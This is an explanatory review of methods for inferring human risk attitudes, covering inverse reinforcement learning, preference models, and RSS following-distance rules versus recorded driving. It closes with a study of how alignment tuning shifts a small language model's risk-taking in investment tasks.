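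Brakes and steering wheels are continuous controls, so each observation is more informative. If a driver brakes with a certain force, slightly harder or softer braking must have looked no better to the driver. For each observed action, Singh and colleagues compute the highest risk score it could have had given that no nearby action looked better, and discard all reweightings that would give it a higher score. If the person acts optimally, this never discards a reweighting in the true set, so an unfinished estimate errs towards caution. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, the estimate came close to the true set after about 20 observations.

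The person's costs are usually unknown too, so the conditions contain products of a cost weight and a distorted probability. Singh and colleagues treat each product as one unknown, then separate the factors by requiring the probabilities to sum to one and scaling the weights to do the same. This worked well in a simulation with 200 observations, but the method is not guaranteed to separate the factors exactly.

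Driving is harder still because drivers plan several decisions ahead. The exact method would require knowing how the driver would have reacted to events that never happened. Singh and colleagues instead use a statistical fit that assumes drivers are more likely to choose low-risk manoeuvres than high-risk ones. They score future decisions with a nested risk measure and adjust the set and the cost weights to make the observed driving as likely as possible. Unlike the exact method, this fit does not guarantee that the estimated set contains the true one.

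### The driving game

Ten people tested this version in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each followed an erratic car, which made a random manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. It held its speed, accelerated or braked with probability 0.3 each, and changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities, and were told to follow as closely as possible without colliding. Each practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

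The participants' risk attitudes varied widely. One participant stayed about six car lengths behind on average, and the probability of braking in their fitted set ranged from roughly 50% to 85%. Another stayed about three car lengths behind, and their fitted set was close to the true odds. In a third participant's set, the probability of braking was very low but the probability of acceleration covered a wide range, which no single α could describe.

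Singh and colleagues also fitted a risk-neutral model to each participant's training minute. In the test minute, the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars better for all ten people, with errors 2.6% to 22% smaller, and about 11% smaller on average. The improvement was largest for the most cautious drivers. These improvements were on new data, which matters because a more flexible model will always fit its training data at least as well as a simpler one.

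The improvement also came when prediction mattered most, with the cars close together. For the participant who stayed six car lengths behind, the risk-neutral model did better in a few stretches when the cars were far apart and a collision was unlikely. When the gap shrank to less than four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model assigned 89% probability to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would get even closer. The two models had learned nearly the same cost weights for this person, so the difference came from the risk measure. Ten people playing a game without physical danger can't represent drivers in general, but their results show that a minute of driving can reveal large differences between individuals.

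### People who gamble to avoid a loss

A coherent risk measure can describe any degree of caution, but it cannot describe someone who seeks risk. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, draw on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Its usual value function is

v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and v(y) = −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses

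where y is the outcome and y₀ the reference point. If k₋ is larger than k₊, losses count for more than equal gains. Exponents below 1 make a person cautious about gains but willing to gamble over losses, which is the typical pattern in experiments with one-off decisions.

Changing the reference point alone can change a decision. For example, a nurse might count losses twice as much as gains, with both exponents at 1. If she regards the long route's cost of 10 as normal, the corridor offers a 98% chance of gaining 5 and a 2% chance of losing 145. The gain is worth 4.9 to her and the loss −5.8, so she takes the long route. If she is used to the corridor and regards 5 as normal, the long route becomes a certain loss of 5, worth −10, while the corridor is a 2% chance of losing 150, worth −6. She now takes the corridor, although the costs and odds are the same, so a fixed α cannot reproduce both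 choices.

To estimate a person's risk attitude, Ratliff and Mazumdar start with a guess at its parameters, calculate how an agent with those parameters would behave, and adjust them to bring that behaviour closer to the person's observed choices. They demonstrated the method on a grid world and on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, which used prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company.

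Singh and colleagues object that the modeller has to choose the form of the curve in advance. This objection applies in part to their own method, which assumes in advance that nobody seeks risk. They also object that every adjustment requires solving the agent's whole decision problem again, which is a serious drawback in large environments.

### Choosing the questions

Learning people's risk attitudes by watching them is slow if informative situations are rare. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, instead use software to design the choices people are given. One intended use is automated financial advice, where firms usually learn a client's risk attitude from a questionnaire.

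The software starts with a list of candidate attitudes, each pairing a cost function with a weighted mixture of CVaRs. In each round it offers two gambles, and the client picks one. The software calculates each candidate's regret, which is how much riskier the client's pick was than the less risky gamble, as measured by that candidate. A candidate's weight is proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where k sets how fast the software learns. Candidates that often rate the client's pick as the riskier gamble soon have almost no weight. For the next round, the software picks a pair of gambles on which the highest-weighted candidates conflict strongly.

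Cheng and colleagues prove that even random questions will eventually identify the right candidate. In their simulations, designed questions identified it much faster. The proof assumes that the true attitude is among the candidates and that clients always choose the better option by their own standards, which real clients often fail to do.

### Learning limits instead of attitudes

Some human caution takes the form of limits, many of them unwritten, such as how close a robot may pass to a bed. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to infer the limits that people share while pursuing different goals. For example, one driver turns left and another right, but both keep their distance from other cars.

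Lindner and colleagues prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe when it represents limits as penalties. For example, under a 1% limit on collisions, the hospital robot does best by taking the corridor on a random half of its trips. A penalty can make that policy optimal only if both routes have exactly the same average reward with the penalty included, because otherwise the robot would always take the route with the higher reward. But if the rewards are equal, always taking the corridor is also optimal, and it leads to a collision on 2% of trips.

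Their own method, CoCoRL, uses no penalties. It describes each demonstrated policy by its average values for features such as speed and distance from others. If the hidden limits are caps on weighted averages of these features, any mixture of two safe policies is also safe. Suppose one nurse's robot averages 0.8 metres per second with three close passes an hour, and another's averages 1.2 metres per second with one. If both are safe, an equal mixture, which averages 1.0 metres per second with two close passes, is safe too. No mixture of the two gives 1.2 metres per second with three close passes, so CoCoRL rules that out. It then looks for the best policy for a new task within the set of mixtures. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe.

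On randomly generated grids, CoCoRL consistently stayed within the limits. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did, even one given the demonstrators' true rewards. Lindner and colleagues also simulated a road intersection, where they learned limits from demonstrations of left and right turns and then applied them to a car going straight on. CoCoRL again stayed within the limits, while inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. With few demonstrations, CoCoRL's safe set was so small that the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well.

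The guarantee holds only if every demonstration is safe and someone has listed the right features. It also covers only limits on averages, which are risk-neutral about safety.

#### Avoiding the unfamiliar

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that uses expert demonstrations to train a safe agent without reconstructing the safety limits. The agent receives the task reward but no information about safety costs. A separate network estimates the probability that each state comes from the demonstrations. In familiar states the agent mostly receives the task reward, and in unfamiliar ones it mostly receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. An estimate of 50% gives a penalty of 0.7, and an estimate of 1% gives 4.6. The method also discourages the agent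 from valuing an unfamiliar state above the closest demonstrated one, so a large reward is less likely to draw it into unfamiliar states.

Papadopoulos and Vouros used keyboard control to record 40 human demonstrations for each of four tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode. The ordinary agent is the one SafeQIL builds on, trained on reward alone.

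| Task | Ordinary agent: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92% but lost much of the reward. The human demonstrators had no safety cost, and on three of the four tasks they also earned more reward than SafeQIL. An older method that infers explicit limits did better than SafeQIL on the circling task, with a safety cost of 5 and about the same reward. On the button task, it reduced the safety cost to 35, but its reward fell to −14.

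These agents were less safe and, on most tasks, less useful than the people they learned from, so they had not learned those people's attitude to risk. Avoiding unfamiliar states is a crude substitute for that attitude. A hospital robot shown only the long route would avoid the corridor, but also an empty new ward.

### Learning from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can demonstrate good behaviour, but people can still say which of two attempts is better. A preference label records that judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how RLHF uses these labels. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to the labels, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The stages that follow initial training now include RLHF, imitation of example answers, and reinforcement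 learning on tasks with checkable results.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, give the standard preference model, named after Bradley and Terry, for two clips of an agent's behaviour:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two clips. Only the gap between them matters. A gap of 0 means an even split among raters, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the better clip, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

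−[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

summed over all comparisons, where the label μ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie.

#### Where the risk attitude goes missing

This model does not describe how people treat uncertainty. Each clip shows one course of events, and the rater already knows how it ended. Suppose the raters watch the hospital robot, and a reward model trained on their labels reproduces the original costs exactly. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward, so the robot takes the corridor. Nobody asked the raters about a 2% chance of a collision, and if someone had, all of them might have chosen the long route.

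The labels can even fail to show how bad a collision is. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a quick trip to a detour, and 99% prefer a quick trip to a collision. The formula then puts a detour 1 point below a quick trip and a collision only 4.6 points below it. A robot that maximises the average reward would then choose the quick trip over the detour even if slightly more than one quick trip in five ended in a collision. The formula would make a collision thirty times as bad as a detour, as in the original costs, only if about one rater in ten trillion preferred the collision. If the raters are unanimous, the formula sets no upper limit on the gap, so its size depends on when training stops and on whatever else limits the reward model.

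These percentages measure how consistently people prefer one clip to another, but not how strongly. Comparisons between bundles of events would measure strength better. If raters split evenly between thirty detours and one collision, the formula gives the collision the weight of thirty detours.

Language models are a partial exception, because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A rater who marks down risky medical advice is thinking about what might happen, so the score reflects some of their caution. But training still maximises the average score. To make the agent risk-averse about the scores themselves, a designer has to add a risk measure such as CVaR, or fit one to people's choices between gambles.

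#### Asking raters for their reasons

Kazantzidis and colleagues ask raters to justify their preferences and use the reasons to adjust the labels. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe and the rater just likes one better, the preferred one gets 0.75. If both are unsafe, they count as a tie.

In the standard preference model, a label of 0.75 fits best when the reward gap between two clips is 1.1, which limits how much a difference in speed or style can affect the reward. No finite gap is large enough for a label of 1, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues present the resulting priority for safety as a theorem. They show that safety labels affect the reward model more strongly where its predictions are uncertain, but they do not establish a bound on unsafe behaviour.

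The researchers tested the method on a car-racing game in which driving on the grass counts as unsafe. A user first drove for about five minutes in a simulator learned from recordings, deliberately visiting unsafe states. The user then answered 500 questions about pairs of short clips from these drives. Giving reasons added less than a second per question. In ten test runs, the resulting car slowed for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It also scored lower, but the difference was statistically significant only against the version that allowed ties.

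A car trained on a second person's labels of the same clips never drove onto the grass in its tests. Among the comparisons both people answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those that included an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest. This suggests that people may agree much more about what is dangerous than about what is good driving, although two people and one game are weak evidence.

A harder version of the game added potholes, and the designers gave each kind of danger its own label strength. When they lowered the pothole label from 1 to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass label had the opposite effect. The dangers were not always separable, though. After the designers also added other cars, slightly weakening the collision label made the car hit more potholes too, because collisions pushed it into them.

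The raters therefore decided which clips were dangerous and why, while the designers decided how much each danger counted. The car's software simulated many sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest predicted total reward, so the justifications only increased the penalty for harm, and neither group gave the car a risk attitude.

### One choice, three explanations

A nurse who sends the hospital robot by the long route may have an α below 0.6, count a collision as more than 255, or believe that the robot hits somebody on more than 3.3% of trips.

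Watching her make the same kind of choice again does not help much. Write H for the extra cost of a collision and p for the probability that she believes. As long as p is below α, her score for the corridor is

5 + H × p / α

Varying the length of the detour can reveal H × p / α, but not H, p or α separately. For example, three nurses might choose between the corridor and a detour. Ada has the correct costs and odds, and α = 0.3. Ben is risk-neutral and knows the odds, but he counts a collision as 505. Carla is risk-neutral and has the correct costs, but she believes that one trip in fifteen ends in a collision. All three score the corridor at 15, so they make the same choice whatever the length of the detour.

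Carla is the easiest to identify. The hospital can offer a second corridor that is equally quick and whose log shows a collision on 4% of trips. Ada and Ben stay with the first corridor because they believe it is safer, while Carla believes it is more dangerous and switches. Both corridors have the same possible outcomes, so the choice doesn't depend on how bad each nurse considers a collision or on her risk attitude. Carla might also switch because she dislikes unknown odds. In either case, showing her the first corridor's log should help.

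Telling Ada and Ben apart requires making the detour a gamble too. In one option, the robot has a 10% chance of having to take the long route. In the other, it has a 0.2% chance of a collision. Otherwise, the trip is quick and safe in both. Both chances are a tenth of what they were in the original choice. Ben scores the detour gamble at 5.5 and the collision gamble at 6, so he still prefers to risk the detour. Ada scores them at 6.7 and 6, so she now prefers to risk the collision. The long route appealed to her because it was certain, and in the gamble it no longer is. Her switch is a version of the Allais paradox.

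| | Corridor, or a detour costing 10 | Usual corridor, or one with a logged 4% | 10% chance of a detour, or 0.2% chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (α = 0.3) | Detour | Usual corridor | Risks the collision |
| Ben (collision costs 505) | Detour | Usual corridor | Risks the detour |
| Carla (believes 6.7%) | Detour | Logged corridor | Risks the collision, if she accepts the stated odds |

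With these costs, the gamble works for any α between 0.06 and 0.6. A more cautious nurse would need a version with smaller probabilities. The gamble cannot distinguish a high cost from a curved cost function, because in a single trip a curve only changes the costs of the three outcomes. Real people also answer less consistently than these three nurses, so a hospital would have to repeat and vary the questions.

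Cheng and colleagues prove general results behind both tests. If only two costs are possible, everybody should choose the option with the smaller chance of the higher cost, whatever their cost function or risk measure. Such choices cannot reveal a risk attitude, so they can be used to test beliefs. With at least three different costs, and under some technical conditions, there is always a pair of gambles that separates two candidate attitudes. They measure a question's power by multiplying what a person with each attitude would lose by giving the other's answer. For Ada and Ben, the original choice has a power of zero, and the gamble has a power of 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

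A robot that learned the wrong explanation would still behave correctly on its usual route and make mistakes only when conditions changed. Suppose the hospital sends the robot to a basement where it can damage crates but not injure anybody. A robot that had learned Ben's attitude would now compare averages, because he was cautious only about injuries, while one that had learned Ada's would apply the same α to the crates.

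The driving game also leaves open whether a driver's caution reflects an aversion to risk or a belief about the odds. The participant who stayed six car lengths behind drove as though the car ahead would brake at least half the time. Nobody had told the participants the odds, so this person may have believed that. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can be read as a test of ambiguity as well as of risk. Another minute of driving with the true odds on the screen would have helped to distinguish the two, because a driver who then closed the gap would probably have been correcting a belief.

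## Are machines that learn from drivers bolder than machines built to rules?

Driving is a good test of whether learned caution differs from designed caution, because engineers have written exact rules for driving and researchers have recorded huge numbers of people doing it. The gap a car leaves to the car in front is the simplest thing to compare. Participants in the driving game chose this gap themselves, but a self-driving car can set it by a rule.

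### A designed following distance

The best-known rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into a set of formulas.

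RSS does not aim for absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay in the parking lot. The aim is that the car should never cause a crash, provided that other drivers stay within reasonable limits. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) }

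where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take before it starts to brake, and a is the hardest it might accelerate in the meantime. After that it must brake at a rate of at least b_min, which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes as the hardest comfortable braking. The last parameter, b_max, is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front one.

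The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's. Suppose both cars travel at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a guide to an open-source RSS library, gives starting values of 1 second for ρ, 3.5 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for the whole second, covers 35 metres and reaches 133 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 170 metres. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 69 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 35 + 170 − 69, or about 135 metres.

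If the gap falls below this distance, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. RSS can be applied to any planner, including one trained on human driving, so it can work as a safety shield. Like other strict shields, it doesn't take probability into account, so the required gap is 135 metres however rarely the car in front makes an emergency stop.

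#### The same formula, bold or cautious

The parameters therefore determine nearly all of the caution. Hasuo quotes an example with a much shorter response time than Intel's. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) chose b_min so that the result would roughly match a German rule of thumb, a gap in metres of half the speed in kilometres per hour. The table applies each set of values to two cars at 120 km/h.

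| Values | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 135 |
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 85 |
| Reimann and colleagues | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 61 |
| Half-the-speed rule | – | – | – | – | 60 |

The choice of b_min matters most. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² while keeping Intel's other values cuts the gap from 135 to 79 metres, because the car must then be ready to brake harder than its passengers might like. Intel's b_max could also be more cautious. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and using that value would require a gap of 158 metres. As b_max grows without limit, the gap approaches 205 metres, the distance needed if everything in front were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that setting because traffic could not flow, and they want regulators to choose the values.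 *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

The proof is mathematical, but the risk attitude comes from human judgments about what counts as reasonable braking. Intel calls its values a conservative starting point, open for discussion. It also worries that they might make a car too defensive for dense traffic, and notes that Germans customarily leave 25 metres at 50 km/h. With Intel's values, the formula requires about 41 metres.

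### How much room drivers leave

Reimann and colleagues applied their version of RSS to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Even with the lenient values in the table, they found 99,656 pairs of cars that came closer than the RSS distance at some point. This count doesn't measure the share of drivers who follow too closely. Only 32,398 of the pairs were safe for at least 0.6 seconds before coming too close. In many of the others, the cars were already too close when they came into the drone's view. Most of the pairs that started out safe (28,881) then stayed too close for at least 0.6 seconds.

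*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports how often drivers broke a formal safe distance that is related to RSS but different from it, assuming a response time of one second. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time at a German merging point and about 4% of the time at a Chinese one. In both places, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The data come from only two stretches of road, both with dense traffic, so they are weak evidence about national habits.

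The size of the shortfall also depends on the standard. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) uses the three-second gap recommended in the United States (100 metres at 120 km/h) and finds that American drivers fell short of it by around 10% on average. Traffic matters too. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) reports many breaches of the legal following distance on a congested highway, where any driver would have struggled to keep it.

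A car that copied the drivers in these recordings would sometimes follow more closely than a car with a formal distance rule. The size of the difference depends on the numbers the rule's designers chose.

#### A formula learned from traffic

Ahn and Kim (2022), in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, made the comparison directly by learning a distance formula from highD. They trained a neural network to predict the speeds of the recorded vehicles, extracted the relationships it had found between them, and had a program search for a simple formula that fitted those relationships. With a scale factor chosen to match the recorded gaps, the result was

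d = (v_r² + v_f + a_r + v_r) / (2 v_f)

where a_r is the rear car's current acceleration. The numbers in their results come out in metres if the speeds are in kilometres per hour. If both cars hold the same speed v, the formula shrinks to v/2 + 1. In other words, the network and the search program had rediscovered the German rule of thumb and added a metre.

At 120 km/h, the learned gap is therefore 61 metres, the same as the designed gap of Reimann and colleagues. One team started from recorded traffic and the other from a physical worst case, but both adjusted their numbers towards what German drivers do or learn to do. The learned formula looks more than twice as bold as Intel's version of RSS, but it is no bolder than the version in the third row of the table.

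Ahn and Kim used another set of RSS values and reported that RSS required 10 to 30 metres more than drivers left, while their own formula required up to 10 metres more. Some of the difference is hard to explain, because they list an RSS distance of 70.9 metres at 120 km/h, whereas the published formula gives about 64 metres with the values they state.

The learned formula is also more cautious than RSS in some situations. When a car at 80 km/h follows one travelling at 120 km/h, the RSS distance in the paper's table is zero, because the front car would take much longer to stop. The learned formula still leaves 27.5 metres, evidently because drivers keep some distance even when it isn't physically necessary.

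Ahn and Kim regard both formulas as safe because they give larger gaps than those in a dataset without accidents. The lack of accidents is weak evidence, because the highD recordings last about 16 hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. Even with many cars in view at once, 16 hours of video would almost certainly contain no fatal crash, however closely people followed. A formula fitted to such data captures the usual gap, but the data contain almost no information about how often that gap is too small.

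Other researchers keep the RSS formula and fit its parameters to traffic data. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, mention two teams that chose parameter values using the highD traffic dataset, and they say the worst-case reasoning in RSS may make driving overconservative. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, calibrated the parameters to recorded driving in Los Angeles. Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Risk Level Set Parameters from Data Sets for Safer Driving*, used a congestion-based measure of risk instead of RSS. They took the boundaries between low, medium and high risk from highD and another traffic dataset, then used them in a simulated self-driving car.

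Fitting a designed rule to drivers' behavior in this way makes traffic smoother, but it also builds their habits into the rule. An auditor who found an RSS formula in such a car would need to know where the formula's parameters came from before judging how cautious the car is.

#### Is a short gap bold?

A driver who stays 60 metres behind the car in front at 120 km/h is 75 metres closer than Intel's version of RSS permits, yet she may not be accepting much more risk. Intel calculates the distance for a car that speeds up at the worst moment and then brakes only half as hard as the car in front. If she holds her speed and then brakes as hard as the car in front, the two braking distances cancel, and she needs only the distance she covers before reacting. Sixty metres gives her 1.8 seconds to react. If she takes 2 seconds, which Intel treats as a common-sense value for human drivers, she would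 need 67 metres, so at 60 she might still hit the car in front, though at a low speed.

She may also see brake lights several cars ahead, or expect other drivers to cut in if she leaves 135 metres open. In either case, she could be risk-neutral. A recorded gap, like the nurses' choices of route, shows how conservative the behaviour is but not the risk attitude behind it.

### Choosing which drivers to copy

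A car can learn traffic offences from recordings as well as following distance, because in behaviour cloning developers train a network to output whatever the recorded driver did in each situation. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) checked four datasets that developers use for predicting and planning movements in traffic.

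In the training portion of Argoverse 2, one of the four datasets, 6.3% of the tracked road users exceeded 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and 0.42% came within two seconds of a collision on their current course. In nuPlan, the figures were 1.3% and close to zero. The driving in a third dataset, DeepUrban, was consistently defensive. Developers could therefore use the same learning method to produce bolder or more cautious cars by switching datasets.

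Some of these offences were not real. Kurenkov and colleagues applied one urban speed limit everywhere. The Lyft dataset also records some vehicles at nearly 100 metres per second, which can only be a measurement error. A network trained on the raw data might learn such errors along with the drivers' habits.

Their remedy is to filter the data first, using thresholds from traffic law and published safety research, including a minimum of 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town. A network trained on the remaining data still learns from people, but only from the drivers or moments that the designed rules allow. But these thresholds would remove only the extremes. A driver who habitually follows a little too closely but never comes within two seconds of a crash would pass the time-to-collision test and stay in the training data.

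The law doesn't specify how much room a driver must leave when changing lanes, so *No driver, No Regulation?* bases its compliance threshold on drivers' habits. Most drivers moved over when the vehicle behind in the target lane was 14 to 20 metres away. A monitor based on those distances checks whether a self-driving car is about as careful as other drivers, not whether it is safe.

### How people want to be driven

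Recordings also don't show whether people want a car to drive as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students, who visited a driving simulator twice. On the first visit, each practised for five to ten minutes and then drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning at a light.

On the second visit, the participants rode as passengers through six of those tasks, which the researchers had combined into four tests. They experienced each test in four driving styles:

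- their own, replayed from the first visit
- another participant's
- an aggressive style that the researchers had recorded
- a defensive style that the researchers had recorded

The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the styles was their own. In pilot runs, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. So the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed out sideways wobble, changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, and shuffled the order of the tasks and styles. They also avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout.

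After each test, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, which averaged features such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns. Thirteen of the 15 participants scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one.

People preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = .0121), and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one test. Their preferences correlated strongly (.86) with the style they believed was theirs, and in each test between 80% and 93% of them gave their top rating to the style they considered most like their own. But between 46% and 67% of them, depending on the test, misidentified which style that was, and the correlation between believed and actual style was only .40.

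Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The high correlation between liking a ride and thinking it resembled one's own driving could also arise because participants assumed that a ride they liked was similar to their own. Either way, customers would probably accept an offer of a car that drives like them, but a car trained on their actual driving would often disappoint them.

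#### Where the pattern fails

If this result is general, learning from demonstrations should produce bolder cars than learning from stated preferences. The four tests only partly support that. The average preferred style was less aggressive than the participants' own by a statistically significant margin in only two, a second expressway test and a left turn at a junction. In the first test, where a slowing car forced a lane change, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the participants' own.

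Several participants had left more room in that test than the researchers' defensive car did, and some of them disliked having that much room when they were passengers. One complained that the car, which was replaying that person's own driving, "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". People who drive very cautiously may therefore prefer a bolder car, just as many others prefer a more cautious one. The study offered only four styles, so its results don't show whether preferences converge on a moderate style or participants settled for the nearest available option.

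The evidence is thin in other ways. Twelve of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and the simulator didn't move, which can make speeds feel lower than they are. The main statistical test used about 60 choices from only 15 people. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests. The direction of the result is still plausible, because earlier research cited by Basu and colleagues found that people preferred lower speeds when somebody else was in control.

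We also can't infer how safe people require a car to be from the driving style they prefer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that society will want self-driving cars to cause a thousand times fewer deaths than human drivers, or one death per billion hours of driving. They based this figure on airbags and aviation standards, not on a survey of the public. If they are right, imitating human drivers isn't enough, because a car that drove exactly as people do would cause a thousand times too many deaths.

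### When designers choose boldness

Written rules can also be bold. The lenient reward functions that Knox and colleagues analysed came from researchers rather than drivers. Those functions were for research prototypes, but Tesla made a bold choice for cars on public roads.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its experimental Full Self-Driving software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did this only on slower roads when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but engineers had written the maximum rolling speed and other conditions into the software rather than having it learn the behavior from drivers. Tesla removed the function with a software update.

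The designed and learned parts of Tesla's "Mad Max" speed profile, introduced in October 2025, are harder to separate. Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next profile down. Tesla decided to offer it, and drivers choose whether to switch it on. But Tesla was by then training its driving software largely on recordings of human drivers, so those drivers probably had a good deal of influence on how a car squeezes into a gap at that setting.

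Earlier that month, the US road-safety regulator had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Those reports predate the Mad Max profile, so it cannot explain them. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light, learned to run lights from human drivers, or followed a setting that someone chose. Better sensors or perception software would address the first cause, different training data would address the second, and the company would have to change the setting to address the third.

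## Does human feedback make language models too cautious?

Language models learn much of their behavior from people's example answers and preference labels. Developers use both to train models away from dangerous, useless or dishonest answers. This training may also make models cautious in decisions where a bolder choice would hurt nobody. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested this in *AI as Decision-Maker* by giving language models imaginary money to invest.

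They first gave 50 models five tasks, a hundred times each. In one task, the model has $10 and can stake any part of it on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would stake everything. Average stakes ranged from $0, for two of Google's small Gemma models, to $9.56, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the 50 models is current, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

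### Tuning a model for good conduct

The more informative experiment used Mistral 7B, a small open model with few built-in restrictions. Ouyang and colleagues tuned it on 178 questions with approved answers: 58 on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty. For example, if a user asks how to make a bomb, the approved answer is an apology and a refusal. The researchers made one version of the model for each quality and one for all three.

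When asked which of three risk attitudes described it, the untuned model chose "risk-averse" in 35 of 100 trials, while all four tuned versions chose it every time. Results on the other tasks were less uniform.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Willingness to take risks (0–10) | Stake in the gamble ($0–10) | Investment in a stock-market fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.28 | 5.65 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 5.40 |
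| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 3.49 |

The version with all three qualities was the most cautious on every task in the table. The helpful and honest versions called themselves risk-averse but invested more in the fund than the untuned model did.

Ouyang and colleagues also had each version read transcripts of investor calls held by large American companies and predict how each company would change its capital spending. A substantial increase scored 1 and a substantial decrease −1. The average score fell from 0.124 for the untuned model to 0.001 for the version with all three qualities. They interpret this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But "no information" and "no change" both scored 0, so a model that had stopped finding anything useful in the transcripts would also average about 0. At least half of this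 version's scores were exactly 0. The versions with a single quality also made lower forecasts than the untuned model, but their forecasts tracked the companies' actual spending more closely.

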